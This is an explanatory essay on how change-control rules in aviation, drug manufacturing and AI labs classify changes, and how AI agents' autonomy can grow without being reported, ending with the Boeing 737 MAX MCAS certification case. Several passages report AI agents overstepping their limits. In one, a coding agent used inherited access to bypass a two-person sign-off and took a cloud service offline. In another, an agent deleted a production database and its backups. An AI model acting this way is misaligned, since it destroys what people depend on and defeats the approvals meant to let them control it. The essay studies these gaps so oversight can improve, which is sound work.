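# When must an increase in AI autonomy be reported? Change-control categories in aviation, medical devices, banking and AI labs

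## What is change control, and how can added autonomy count as a minor change?

Change control is the procedure by which an organisation records, classifies, reviews and approves changes to a system or a policy. Aircraft manufacturers, medical device makers, banks and AI developers all use some form of it. Someone proposes a change, and someone else, often on the same team, classifies it as, for example, minor, procedural or material. The category determines who must review the change and whether the organisation reports it to a regulator.

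This arrangement works less well for AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code, sending messages or paying out money. An organisation can let an agent do more and more on its own through adjustments that each look too small to report. Regulators wrote most of the relevant rules with other products in mind, so their implications for agents often have to be inferred.

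*CM-3*, a security control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a short version of the procedure. The organisation first decides which types of change to control. It reviews each proposed change of those types, considering the effects on security and privacy, and approves or rejects it. It then documents the decision, carries out approved changes, keeps the records for a period it chooses and monitors the whole process. Changes of any other type do not go through this review.

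### Why organisations sort changes

Review takes expert time, and a working system changes constantly. If correcting a typo in an error message required the same review as new braking software, reviewers would fall behind and urgent repairs would wait alongside trivial ones. Sorting changes into categories assumes that most are harmless and that someone can identify the others with little effort.

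*Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019) applies this reasoning to changes in how drugs already on the market are manufactured. It is a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical standards for medicines. These changes range from low to high potential risk, and ICH argues that sorting them by risk uses both industry's and regulators' resources efficiently. Delay can also be harmful, because timely changes matter for a drug's quality, safety and availability.

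Reviewers can also run out of attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve an agent's steps one by one stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper is about users supervising agents, not officials reading change notices, but it seems fair to expect something similar of any reviewer with a long enough backlog.

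### Recording, notification and prior approval

ICH recommends three tiers for reporting changes. Under prior approval, the company must wait for the regulator to review and approve a change before making it. Under notification, meant for moderate-risk to low-risk changes, the company sends a formal notice within a fixed period before or after the change but doesn't need the regulator's approval. The company records all other changes in its own quality system without reporting them, though inspectors may check them later. The names vary by country. A table from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides notification into moderate and low, and labels the lowest tier "not reported". A moderate notice may be called "CBE 30" in one region and "Type IB" in another.

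The tiers differ in how much an outsider can know and do about a change. If the change is only recorded, an inspector has to come and open the right file to find it. Notification informs the authority, but the change goes ahead if the authority doesn't respond. Under prior approval, the change can't go ahead until the authority approves it.

### Autonomy is not capability

A system's autonomy is what it may decide or do without a person approving it. It depends on the kinds of action open to the system, the size of their effects, how often a person checks and how long the system runs unattended. Capability is how well the system performs a task. The two often rise together, but an organisation can increase autonomy without changing capability.

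*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows this with an imaginary agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. Its model, tools, environment and task stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At the lowest of five levels, the user does the planning and the agent suggests search queries. At the fourth, the agent does the work and returns to the user only for things like a login or final approval of the format. At the fifth, the user can watch a log and press an emergency off-switch. The paper's definition of autonomy is narrower than the one above, because it treats access to more tools separately, as "agency". Change control should cover both, because dropping an approval and adding a permission each let the agent do more without anyone's agreement.

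The same model gains autonomy when a manager removes a person's approval step, when an administrator widens a permission, or when a user lets a run go on for an hour instead of ten minutes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil keeps two scales for this reason, one for what an agent can do and one for what it is allowed to do. A company agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data scores four out of five on capability. The company allows it level three, at which a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The agent could also run at level two, where it only gives advice, and the company may move it between the two levels without reassessing its capability. ExxonMobil's procedure does include a risk assessment when the level is chosen, but a change form that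 recorded only capability would show the same score of four before and after the agent moved from giving advice to taking action.

Autonomy can also grow without the developer changing anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people use Claude Code, a coding agent that by default requires the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time; by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) went from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise in the longest stretches was smooth across model releases, whereas better model capability alone should have produced jumps. Experienced users still supervised the agent, but their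 role shifted from approving actions beforehand to stepping in afterwards. They interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for newer users.

Greater autonomy matters for safety even when the model is unchanged. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported incidents and concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does before a person is involved again. The typical failure was a bad output that someone could still reject when a person was involved at every step, but more often a completed action when people were involved less frequently.

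### Four design choices

Whether added autonomy gets noticed under a change-control regime depends mostly on who classifies the change, which baseline they compare it with, what measure they use, and what the assigned category triggers.

Under self-classification, the party making the change picks its category. NIST goes further and lets the organisation decide which changes are controlled at all. ICH takes a middle course, in which the company proposes which manufacturing details are legally binding and how it will report changes to them, and the regulator assesses the proposal. There is a good case for letting developers classify changes, since they know the system best. But they also have a reason to avoid high categories, which bring them delay and paperwork, and they tend to see a change in terms of the problem it solved for them. A team that removes an approval step may sincerely see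 the change only as a way to shorten a queue. With some agents, it is unclear who would file a change report. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses agents that install plugins, rewrite their own standing instructions or start sub-agents that nobody listed, so the authorised configuration may no longer exist by the next call.

Whether a change counts as small depends on which earlier version it is compared with. If that is always the previous version, small steps can add up to a large total change, known as cumulative drift, that never appears in any filing. Schemes designed for autonomy can have this problem too. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap an agent's autonomy level and are renewed when its tools or environment change, but they would allow faster renewal for "minor" updates given that a prior version was approved. *Are You Still the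 Agent I Authorized?* (2026) instead measures an evolving agent against the authority the user originally granted. The agent may lose authority freely, needs evidence to gain it, and can never exceed the ceiling the user set.

Which changes are detected also depends on what the baseline contains. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* treats the authorised party as the model plus its instructions, memory, tools and means of delegating work, because comparing models alone would miss changes to the other components. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the possibility of tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its whole configuration, so that any change forces a new authorisation. This would catch every configuration change, but it would also bring back the overload that categories exist to prevent.

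Some rules set a quantitative threshold and put any change that reaches it in a higher category. Others use a qualitative trigger, a listed kind of change that goes into the higher category whatever its size. The usual numbers are a poor measure of changes in autonomy, because removing an approval step may mean editing one setting, while a complete redesign of the screens can leave the agent's authority unchanged. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes judging a change of any size by its effect on what the agent may do.

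Doing this with a number is harder because the field has no standard way of measuring how autonomous an agent is (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. An agent's score on these does not change when a manager removes the human approver, even though the agent then has more autonomy.

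Even an accurate change category achieves little if it triggers no action. If a company correctly records five small increases in autonomy in an internal log, the regulator won't learn of them until an inspection. If the company sends a notification for each increase, months apart and possibly to different officials, the regulator will see the total only if someone is responsible for adding them up. Prior approval is stronger, but a reviewer who sees only the latest increase may approve all five. An approval rule also depends on who can satisfy it. Wang and colleagues recount a case from December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was given a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated access. That access let it bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours.

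### A hypothetical refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests, and at first a person approves every decision. Over the next five months the retailer makes five changes, none of them to the model.

| Month | Share of refunds the agent decides alone | A plausible reason to file the change as minor |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | |
| 1 | 20% | Covers only small, routine refunds; people still decide four cases in five |
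| 2 | 40% | Same setting as last month, same size of step, no complaints so far |
| 3 | 60%, and the agent can now edit customers' payment details | Same step again; the new permission fixes refunds that bounce because a card has expired |
| 4 | 80% | Reviewers were approving nearly all of these cases anyway |
| 5 | 95% | The smallest increase yet; the hardest cases still go to a person |

A manager could reasonably give each of these reasons in good faith, and a colleague who saw only that month's form would probably approve the change. The payment-details permission differs from the others because it adds a new kind of action, not just more of an existing one. But it is included in a change described mainly by a percentage and justified by a customer-service problem.

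Official advice recommends expanding autonomy in steps, so the staircase pattern doesn't suggest that anyone has something to hide either. The retailer could cite two documents in its defence. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with its American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The trade publication TechInformed reported that the guidance recommends starting with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of a meeting of AI developers, government institutes and academics, recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, but it also says that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy.

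### Three routes past notification

If the retailer was under a duty to notify someone of significant changes and never did, there are three quite different explanations.

One is honest misclassification, where the rule covers the change but the person applying it chooses the wrong category. This mistake is easy to make with permissions because their names can understate what they allow. In another of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent on a routine task used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed the agent to destroy live data, and it deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. Someone could have classified that token as a minor permission by honest mistake.

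Deliberate splitting produces the same paperwork. Here the retailer wants 95 per cent from the beginning and divides the increase into five steps to avoid the full review that a single jump would need. Even an early plan that states the 95 per cent target proves little, because a careful staged rollout has a target too. The relevant evidence would be whether the retailer based the steps on test results or sized them to stay below the reporting threshold, and whether the reviewer saw the target.

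The remaining possibility is that the rule has no category for autonomy. Suppose the retailer must report only a new model, a new purpose or a fall in accuracy. None of the five changes fits these categories, so the retailer has filed everything correctly and the regulator still doesn't know about the added autonomy. Training the staff or punishing evasion would not help, since nobody made a mistake or evaded anything. Autonomy can also grow without any change to file. Wang and colleagues count 44 incidents in which permissions or decisions that people had delegated for one purpose gradually extended into broader activities. Their sample comes from public reports, so the count is weak evidence of how common this is. In these incidents, the original grant stayed in force after its conditions had changed, and nobody had to renew it.

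## How do aviation rules sort design changes, and where does added automation fall?

A manufacturer needs some form of approval for every change to a certified aircraft design. The category of the change determines who examines it and which edition of the safety standards applies. The approved design, called the type design, consists of the drawings, specifications and limits that define a model. Its approval is called a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU.

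Neither agency sorts design changes by how much an aircraft may do without a pilot's agreement, so applicants have to fit added automation into categories based on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability and operation.

### Minor and major changes

*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), divides design changes into minor and major. Under section 21.93, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. The section classes all other changes as major and sets no numerical threshold for "appreciable".

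For a major change, section 21.97 requires the applicant to give the FAA supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements, and certify this in a statement. For a minor change, section 21.95 allows approval under "a method acceptable to the FAA" before the applicant submits any data. A minor change can therefore be approved through an agreed procedure before an FAA official reviews it.

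In practice the applicant usually makes the first classification, though section 21.93 doesn't assign that job to anyone. MARPA, a trade group for makers of replacement parts, objected to draft FAA guidance that would have required applicants to identify each change as minor or major. It argued in *21.93 new proposed standards for distinguishing major minor changes in type design* (2009) that classifying minor changes can help with compliance but that the regulation doesn't require it.

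"Operational characteristics" is the phrase in section 21.93 most likely to cover added automation. If new software takes an action that a pilot used to take, the crew operates the aircraft differently, and that effect would be hard to call negligible. A minor classification is easier to defend when an existing function acts slightly sooner or more often.

The rules treat noise more strictly. For most aircraft types, any voluntary design change that may increase noise is an "acoustical change", in addition to being minor or major. Section 21.93 has similar labels for emissions and fuel efficiency. These triggers are qualitative, because a possible increase is enough. Automation has no such label, although the FAA could add one without changing the split between minor and major.

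### When a major change is "significant"

Major changes must also comply with section 21.101, the changed product rule. Safety standards improve over the decades, but manufacturers often prefer to modify an old design rather than certify a new one. The rule therefore requires by default that a change, and every area it affects, meet the standards in force on the date of the application. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the applicant may use older standards, though none older than those in the existing type certificate.

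A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate for a larger, "substantial" change, one so extensive that the FAA finds a substantially complete investigation of compliance necessary.

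| Category | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | Approval by a method the FAA accepts, before it receives data |
| Major, not significant | Appreciable effect, but configuration, construction and certification assumptions still hold | Approval based on submitted data; older standards may apply |
| Major, significant | Configuration, construction or certification assumptions no longer hold | Latest standards for the changed and affected areas, with exceptions |
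| Substantial | So extensive that compliance needs a substantially complete investigation | New type certificate |

The "significant" classification determines which standards apply to a change that the applicant has already brought to the FAA. It does not affect whether the FAA learns of the change.

Even a change classed as "not significant" can face requirements beyond the old standards. FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the agency's guidance on the rule, gives the example of an electronic air data display added to an older aeroplane whose standards don't require protection against lightning or strong radio fields. The FAA still requires that protection for the display. It can also write special conditions for a novel feature that no existing standard covers. A novel automated function could therefore face new requirements even if the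 change is classed as not significant.

### How the FAA adds up earlier changes

The FAA adopted the 2000 version of the changed product rule partly because incremental changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product", according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). Section 21.101 requires the agency to consider "all previous relevant design changes" when it decides whether a change is significant.

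In an example from the FAA guidance, an applicant proposes a 5 per cent weight increase for an aircraft that has already had increases of 4 and 3 per cent, neither of which led to an update of the standards it must meet. The applicant must treat the proposal as an increase of about 12 per cent. For transport aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners, the guidance lists a weight increase of more than 10 per cent as significant, a threshold that none of the three increases would have crossed alone. The count restarts each time the relevant standards are brought up to date.

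Under the guidance, an applicant who plans to reach a goal through several changes should disclose all of them with the first application, and the FAA will classify them together. If the FAA later discovers that an application belongs to a sequence, it reconsiders whether the changes are significant as a group. This counters the deliberate splitting of a large change into smaller ones, provided that the FAA learns of the plan or recognises the pattern.

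This method would be harder to apply to automation. The guidance gives thrust, weight and fuselage length as examples of effects that accumulate, and each can be measured in a standard unit. There is no agreed unit for measuring the combined effect of changes such as an extra autopilot mode and the removal of a crew confirmation.

The FAA's grouping of changes could also separate steps that together increase autonomy. The FAA treats changes as related when one depends on another. It groups a longer fuselage, a higher weight and more thrust if all three serve to carry more passengers, but it may treat a flight-deck upgrade made at the same time separately because the upgrade has a different purpose. The retailer in the earlier refund example could similarly present the permission to edit payment details as unrelated to the rising share of refunds that the agent decides alone.

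There is a bigger gap for minor changes. The guidance applies to major changes and treats minor ones as automatically not significant. A later major change might bring earlier minor ones into the count, since the rule refers to all previous relevant changes. But if every change is classified as minor, no one ever has to assess them together.

### When the manufacturer's staff act for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, the agency delegates to whole organisations, including large manufacturers. Each organisation sets up a unit of its own employees, who represent the FAA when they carry out tests and inspections and make findings of compliance, within limits the FAA sets. Without this arrangement, the FAA would need far more staff.

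A company's ODA unit can be the accepted means of approving a minor change, so the company's employees may be the only people who look at it. Under FAA guidance, the applicant proposes whether a change is significant, but the agency makes the final decision. Self-classification therefore has the most influence over the changes that the FAA is least likely to see.

The agency can also correct a classification only if it receives an accurate description of the change. This weakness became notorious with MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. The reforms that followed included a late 2023 policy statement that requires manufacturers to classify changes as major if they meet certain thresholds, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Makes Progress On Required Certification Changes*.

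### EASA's version of the test

EASA's rule 21.A.91 uses nearly the same test as section 21.93. A minor change has no appreciable effect on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. The European list also includes operational suitability data, which cover, for example, the minimum training pilots need for an aircraft type. That could help catch added automation, because a function that changes what pilots must know can be a major change even if the hardware stays the same.

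EASA's guidance is more specific about software. Engineers assign aircraft software a level based on how severe the consequences of its failure could be, with level A for catastrophic failures and level B for the next most severe. A change to the executable code at either level is normally major, unless it only varies a parameter within a range the manufacturer has already verified. The guidance also classes changes that affect handling qualities as major, including adjustments to how strongly the flight controls respond and functional changes to their software. A small edit can therefore be major because of what it controls. The guidance is less strict about software at lower levels, so this rule depends on the severity rating being right.

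Europe also relies on company staff. A manufacturer with an EASA design organisation approval can classify changes itself and approve minor ones under procedures the agency has accepted. Its engineers act for the company, whereas members of an ODA unit act for the regulator. In both systems, a minor change can go ahead without an official examining it individually.

### Air traffic providers notify first

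In EU air traffic management, Regulation 2017/373 requires a service provider to notify the competent authority, usually a national regulator, when it plans a change of any size to its "functional system". The authority then decides whether to review the change.

The authority must base that choice on specific, valid and documented criteria. At a minimum, the criteria must lead to a review when two factors are significant in combination, namely the likelihood that the provider's safety argument is complex or unfamiliar to the provider and the severity of the possible consequences. The provider must notify the authority of every change. If the authority decides to review one, the provider may not put it into service until the authority has approved the safety argument. Otherwise, the provider completes its own safety assessment and goes ahead.

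A functional system includes procedures and people as well as equipment. The regulation has no category for autonomy, but this definition appears broad enough to cover a change in which a provider removes a controller's confirmation step without altering the software. An aircraft's type design describes a product, so a change in who makes a decision fits less naturally there.

The provider still writes the notification and decides where one change ends and the next begins, so the authority would have to connect a series of small changes itself.

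### Which kinds of automation count as significant?

The FAA's examples show how the changed product rule treats particular kinds of automation. The agency adopted them jointly with EASA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. An industry committee has since proposed revisions in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), but these are only recommendations to the agency.

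| Change | Current FAA guidance | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flight crew on a transport aeroplane | Significant when combined with a flight-deck update | Significant with or without the update |
| First automatic landing system on a transport aeroplane | Significant | Significant, unless the approved design already provided for it |
| Piloted helicopter becomes optionally piloted | No example | Significant |
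| Emergency automatic landing on a small aeroplane or helicopter | No example | Not significant |
| More functions for an existing helicopter autopilot | No example | Not significant if the pilot interface needs no new verification methods |

Among the triggers for a significant change, a reduction in crew applies most clearly to autonomy. The current example requires a new flight deck as well, which suggests a large engineering project. The committee would remove that condition because the effect on workload matters even if the equipment hardly changes. It would also add a move "from manned to autonomous or unmanned operation" to the examples of changes that could invalidate certification assumptions. This would be the first explicit mention of autonomy in the guidance on significance.

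Smaller increases in automation are less likely to count as significant. Under current guidance, installing an autopilot on a transport aeroplane is usually not significant, but it can become significant if it brings new failure modes. The committee would add autopilot installation to the examples of significant changes, but would class an autothrottle on a small aeroplane and most helicopter flight-deck software updates as not significant. Such updates could add a good deal of automation to an aircraft without changing the number of pilots.

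Emergency automatic landing shows how little these categories track autonomy. The system flies and lands the aircraft when nobody on board can, yet the committee considers it not significant because it is meant for use when the pilot is incapacitated and plays no part in normal flight. That judgement is reasonable, since the alternative is probably a crash. But it depends on the system being used only in emergencies, and a manufacturer that later offered it for routine landings would need a new classification.

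Under the proposed exception, the committee would treat switching on automatic landing later as not significant if the approved design already provided for it, because the original certification assumptions still hold. That makes sense if the first review examined the aircraft with the function working. A similar case is an AI agent that can do more than its operator currently allows. Its developer could not rely on the same argument to turn on a permission if reviewers had only assessed the system with that permission off.

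The committee's judgement warrants some caution. Its 23 voting members came from manufacturers, suppliers and trade associations. Sixteen agreed with the text as written, six agreed with comments or exceptions, and one did not submit a ballot. A working group of aviation authorities had warned in 2025 that the committee's earlier definition of a product-level change would probably reduce the number of changes found significant. The committee simplified the definition in response.

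The authorities also want a firmer baseline for deciding when accumulated changes require a new type certificate. Under their proposal, the FAA would compare the changed aircraft with a "reference type design", a recorded configuration that meets one edition of the standards throughout. This fixed reference would stop each modified version from becoming the starting point for the next comparison. The committee does not generally favour the idea but set out a compromise that would allow a certificate to have several references. The threshold for a new certificate would still be very high. One of the committee's helicopter examples combines a new number of main rotor blades, a 40 per cent weight increase and a conversion to integrated avionics.

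The FAA aimed to update the changed product rule by the end of 2025, as Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. In August 2026, the eCFR still showed section 21.101 as last amended in February 2024.

### Moving up an AI level

EASA does have a scale for AI, which describes how a person and a machine divide authority. At level 1, the system assists a person by supplying information (1A) or supporting decisions (1B). At level 2, it teams with a person, either carrying out tasks under their direction (2A) or sharing the work more flexibly and taking on some authority (2B). At level 3, it decides and acts largely on its own, with a human override (3A) or without one (3B).

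In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers levels 1 and 2, and the agency planned a further proposal to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. The levels help determine how much evidence an applicant must supply, for example on how people work with the system. They are not change categories, and 21.A.91 does not refer to them, so a move from 1B to 2A is major only if it appreciably affects one of the characteristics in the ordinary test. On a flight deck it very likely would, because the pilot goes from choosing an action to supervising one.

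The FAA has no equivalent scale. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours introducing AI in steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. A system that adapts in service can start to behave differently without anyone filing a design change. The roadmap is a statement of direction and did not change section 21.93.

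In both jurisdictions, a gain in autonomy comes under the rules mainly through its effects on safety and operation. Engineers judge many of these effects in the system safety assessment, where they identify how a system could fail, rate the consequences and show that the worst failures are sufficiently improbable. The FAA (2024) revised its requirements for these assessments on transport aeroplanes. A function that gains the power to move a control surface can usually do more harm than one that only displays advice, so its failures should be rated as more severe and it should receive more scrutiny.

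A function's autonomy can also increase without changing its failure rating. Suppose engineers cautiously assumed, when rating a function, that the crew's confirmation step would never stop a bad command. If the manufacturer later removes that step, the worst failure and its rating stay the same, even though the aircraft now acts without the crew's confirmation.

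## How did a change to the 737 MAX's flight control software escape key FAA engineers?

About a year before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing made one of the aircraft's automatic flight controls, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), much more powerful. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. MCAS later contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people.

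Boeing made the change while the FAA was still reviewing the design, so the distinction between minor and major changes to an approved aircraft didn't directly apply. The FAA's certification engineers would learn of the change only if Boeing updated the documents under review or somebody told them.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In a steep test turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but FAA rules require it to stay smooth. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

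*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the most detailed account of how the design changed. At first MCAS could act only at high speed, when both the g-force and the angle of attack were above set values, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. The programme's leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, and the FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

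The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. This weakness existed before the redesign. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who was also authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In the version that went into service, a false reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

Boeing had used a more cautious version of the software on a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. A tanker pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick, whereas a MAX pilot had to carry out the emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

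### Why the limit didn't limit the total

The 2.5-degree maximum applied to a single activation. The FAA (2020), in its review of the aircraft's return to service, explained that repeated activations could move the stabiliser much further, because each command moved it by a fixed amount from its current position. If a faulty sensor kept indicating a high angle of attack, MCAS would push the nose down, and the pilot would typically use an electric trim switch to move the stabiliser back. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which would push the nose down again five seconds later. The cycle could continue for as long as the false reading lasted.

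If each activation adds 2.5 degrees and the pilot takes out only 1.5 degrees before releasing the switch, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position after the first activation, 3.5 after the second and 4.5 after the third, even though no single command has exceeded the limit. A pilot could keep the aircraft balanced by taking out the full 2.5 degrees every time, but would have to keep doing so while dealing with the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off.

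Pilots normally control pitch with the elevator, a smaller movable surface on the tail, but beyond a certain point it can't make up for a badly positioned stabiliser. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move if MCAS activated twice and the pilot did not respond. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the Indonesian flight and four times in the minutes before the Ethiopian crash.

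Boeing's engineers had discussed this possibility. In June 2016, a few months after the redesign, a test pilot reported that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". A meeting two days later settled on an easy fix for the test pilot's problem and concluded that a false sensor reading required no redesign. According to the notes, all the changes were minimal and therefore needed no more flight testing.

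After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate MCAS only once each time the angle rises too high. It also limited MCAS's total effect, so that the system stops moving the stabiliser while the pilot still has enough elevator control. The old limit was measured from the stabiliser's latest position, much as a change form may compare a system only with its previous version.

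### How the old hazard rating survived

In an aircraft safety assessment, a "catastrophic" failure is one expected to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, no single component failure should be able to cause one. The next most severe rating is "hazardous." The rating determines how much analysis and backup equipment a system needs.

Boeing based its severity rating for an unwanted MCAS activation on how quickly pilots would react. In simulator sessions in 2012, one test pilot recognised the problem in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would react too slowly and rate the failure as "catastrophic". Boeing kept the rating at "hazardous" and assumed a four-second response, in line with FAA guidance. The international experts who later reviewed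 the certification found no studies to support that guidance.

Six internal Boeing documents, dated July 2015 to June 2018, repeated the rating and the warning about slow reactions. They stated that Boeing had assessed the failure only in steep turns, the manoeuvre for which it had first designed MCAS. The wording hardly changed after Boeing gave MCAS its low-speed role and larger range of movement.

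Boeing also judged repeated activation to be "no worse" than a single activation. According to a presentation it gave the FAA after the first crash, the reasoning was in an email about a pilots' meeting in June 2016, not in the formal certification records. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the combination of alarms that a faulty sensor would cause.

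The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) compiled a timeline of the certification. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, Boeing revised its hazard assessment in 2016 and again found that a reaction time of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic. Boeing did not submit the revised assessment to the FAA. It also did not submit a separate analysis that identified failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely, because it considered that analysis an internal document.

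The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as MCAS evolved, nor some of the documents it was required to give the FAA. The two accounts are compatible if Boeing revised some of its internal papers but not the ones the FAA was relying on.

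No clear rule required Boeing to report the change. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told House staff that someone would have had to update the certification plans to inform the FAA of a change to MCAS. The international reviewers found that the plans had not been updated to cover its low-speed role. Teal had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly.

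### Who at the FAA knew

Boeing planned to have FAA pilots try the new MCAS in a simulator in June 2016 and in flight in July. FAA test pilots learned of its wider range that summer. Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff but played it down.

The FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment told the Inspector General that he hadn't known about the increased power. He recommended letting Boeing's own authorised staff give the final approval, which the FAA had originally kept for itself. In December 2016 the FAA accepted the stabiliser safety assessment and delegated that approval to Boeing.

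This was part of a wider handover of certification work from the FAA to Boeing. In late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the agency's behalf.

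The officials responsible for pilot training were in a different part of the FAA. At about 8 am on 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign. At 11.16 am, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed one of these officials asking to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed, believing MCAS still had its original design. House staff could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the email.

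For commercial reasons, Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money.

FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail for the first time in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Their draft report was still with FAA managers when the second aircraft crashed.

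### Did the process fail, or did Boeing get around it?

The official reviews largely agree about these events, but they differ on how much blame belongs to Boeing and how much to the rules.

House staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA, but mainly Boeing. Their main evidence against Boeing is the record of a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

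Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and had called it new. It also said that it had told the FAA several times about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the final version in flight tests. Its experts had judged that crews could manage repeated activation with well-known procedures.

Much of this is probably true, since House staff themselves accept that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, including some that described it as new. But it doesn't explain why Boeing left key documents out of date, and telling a test pilot how an aircraft behaves is a poor substitute for telling the engineer reviewing the hazard rating.

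The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found more fault with the process. Its 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS. One reason was that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it.

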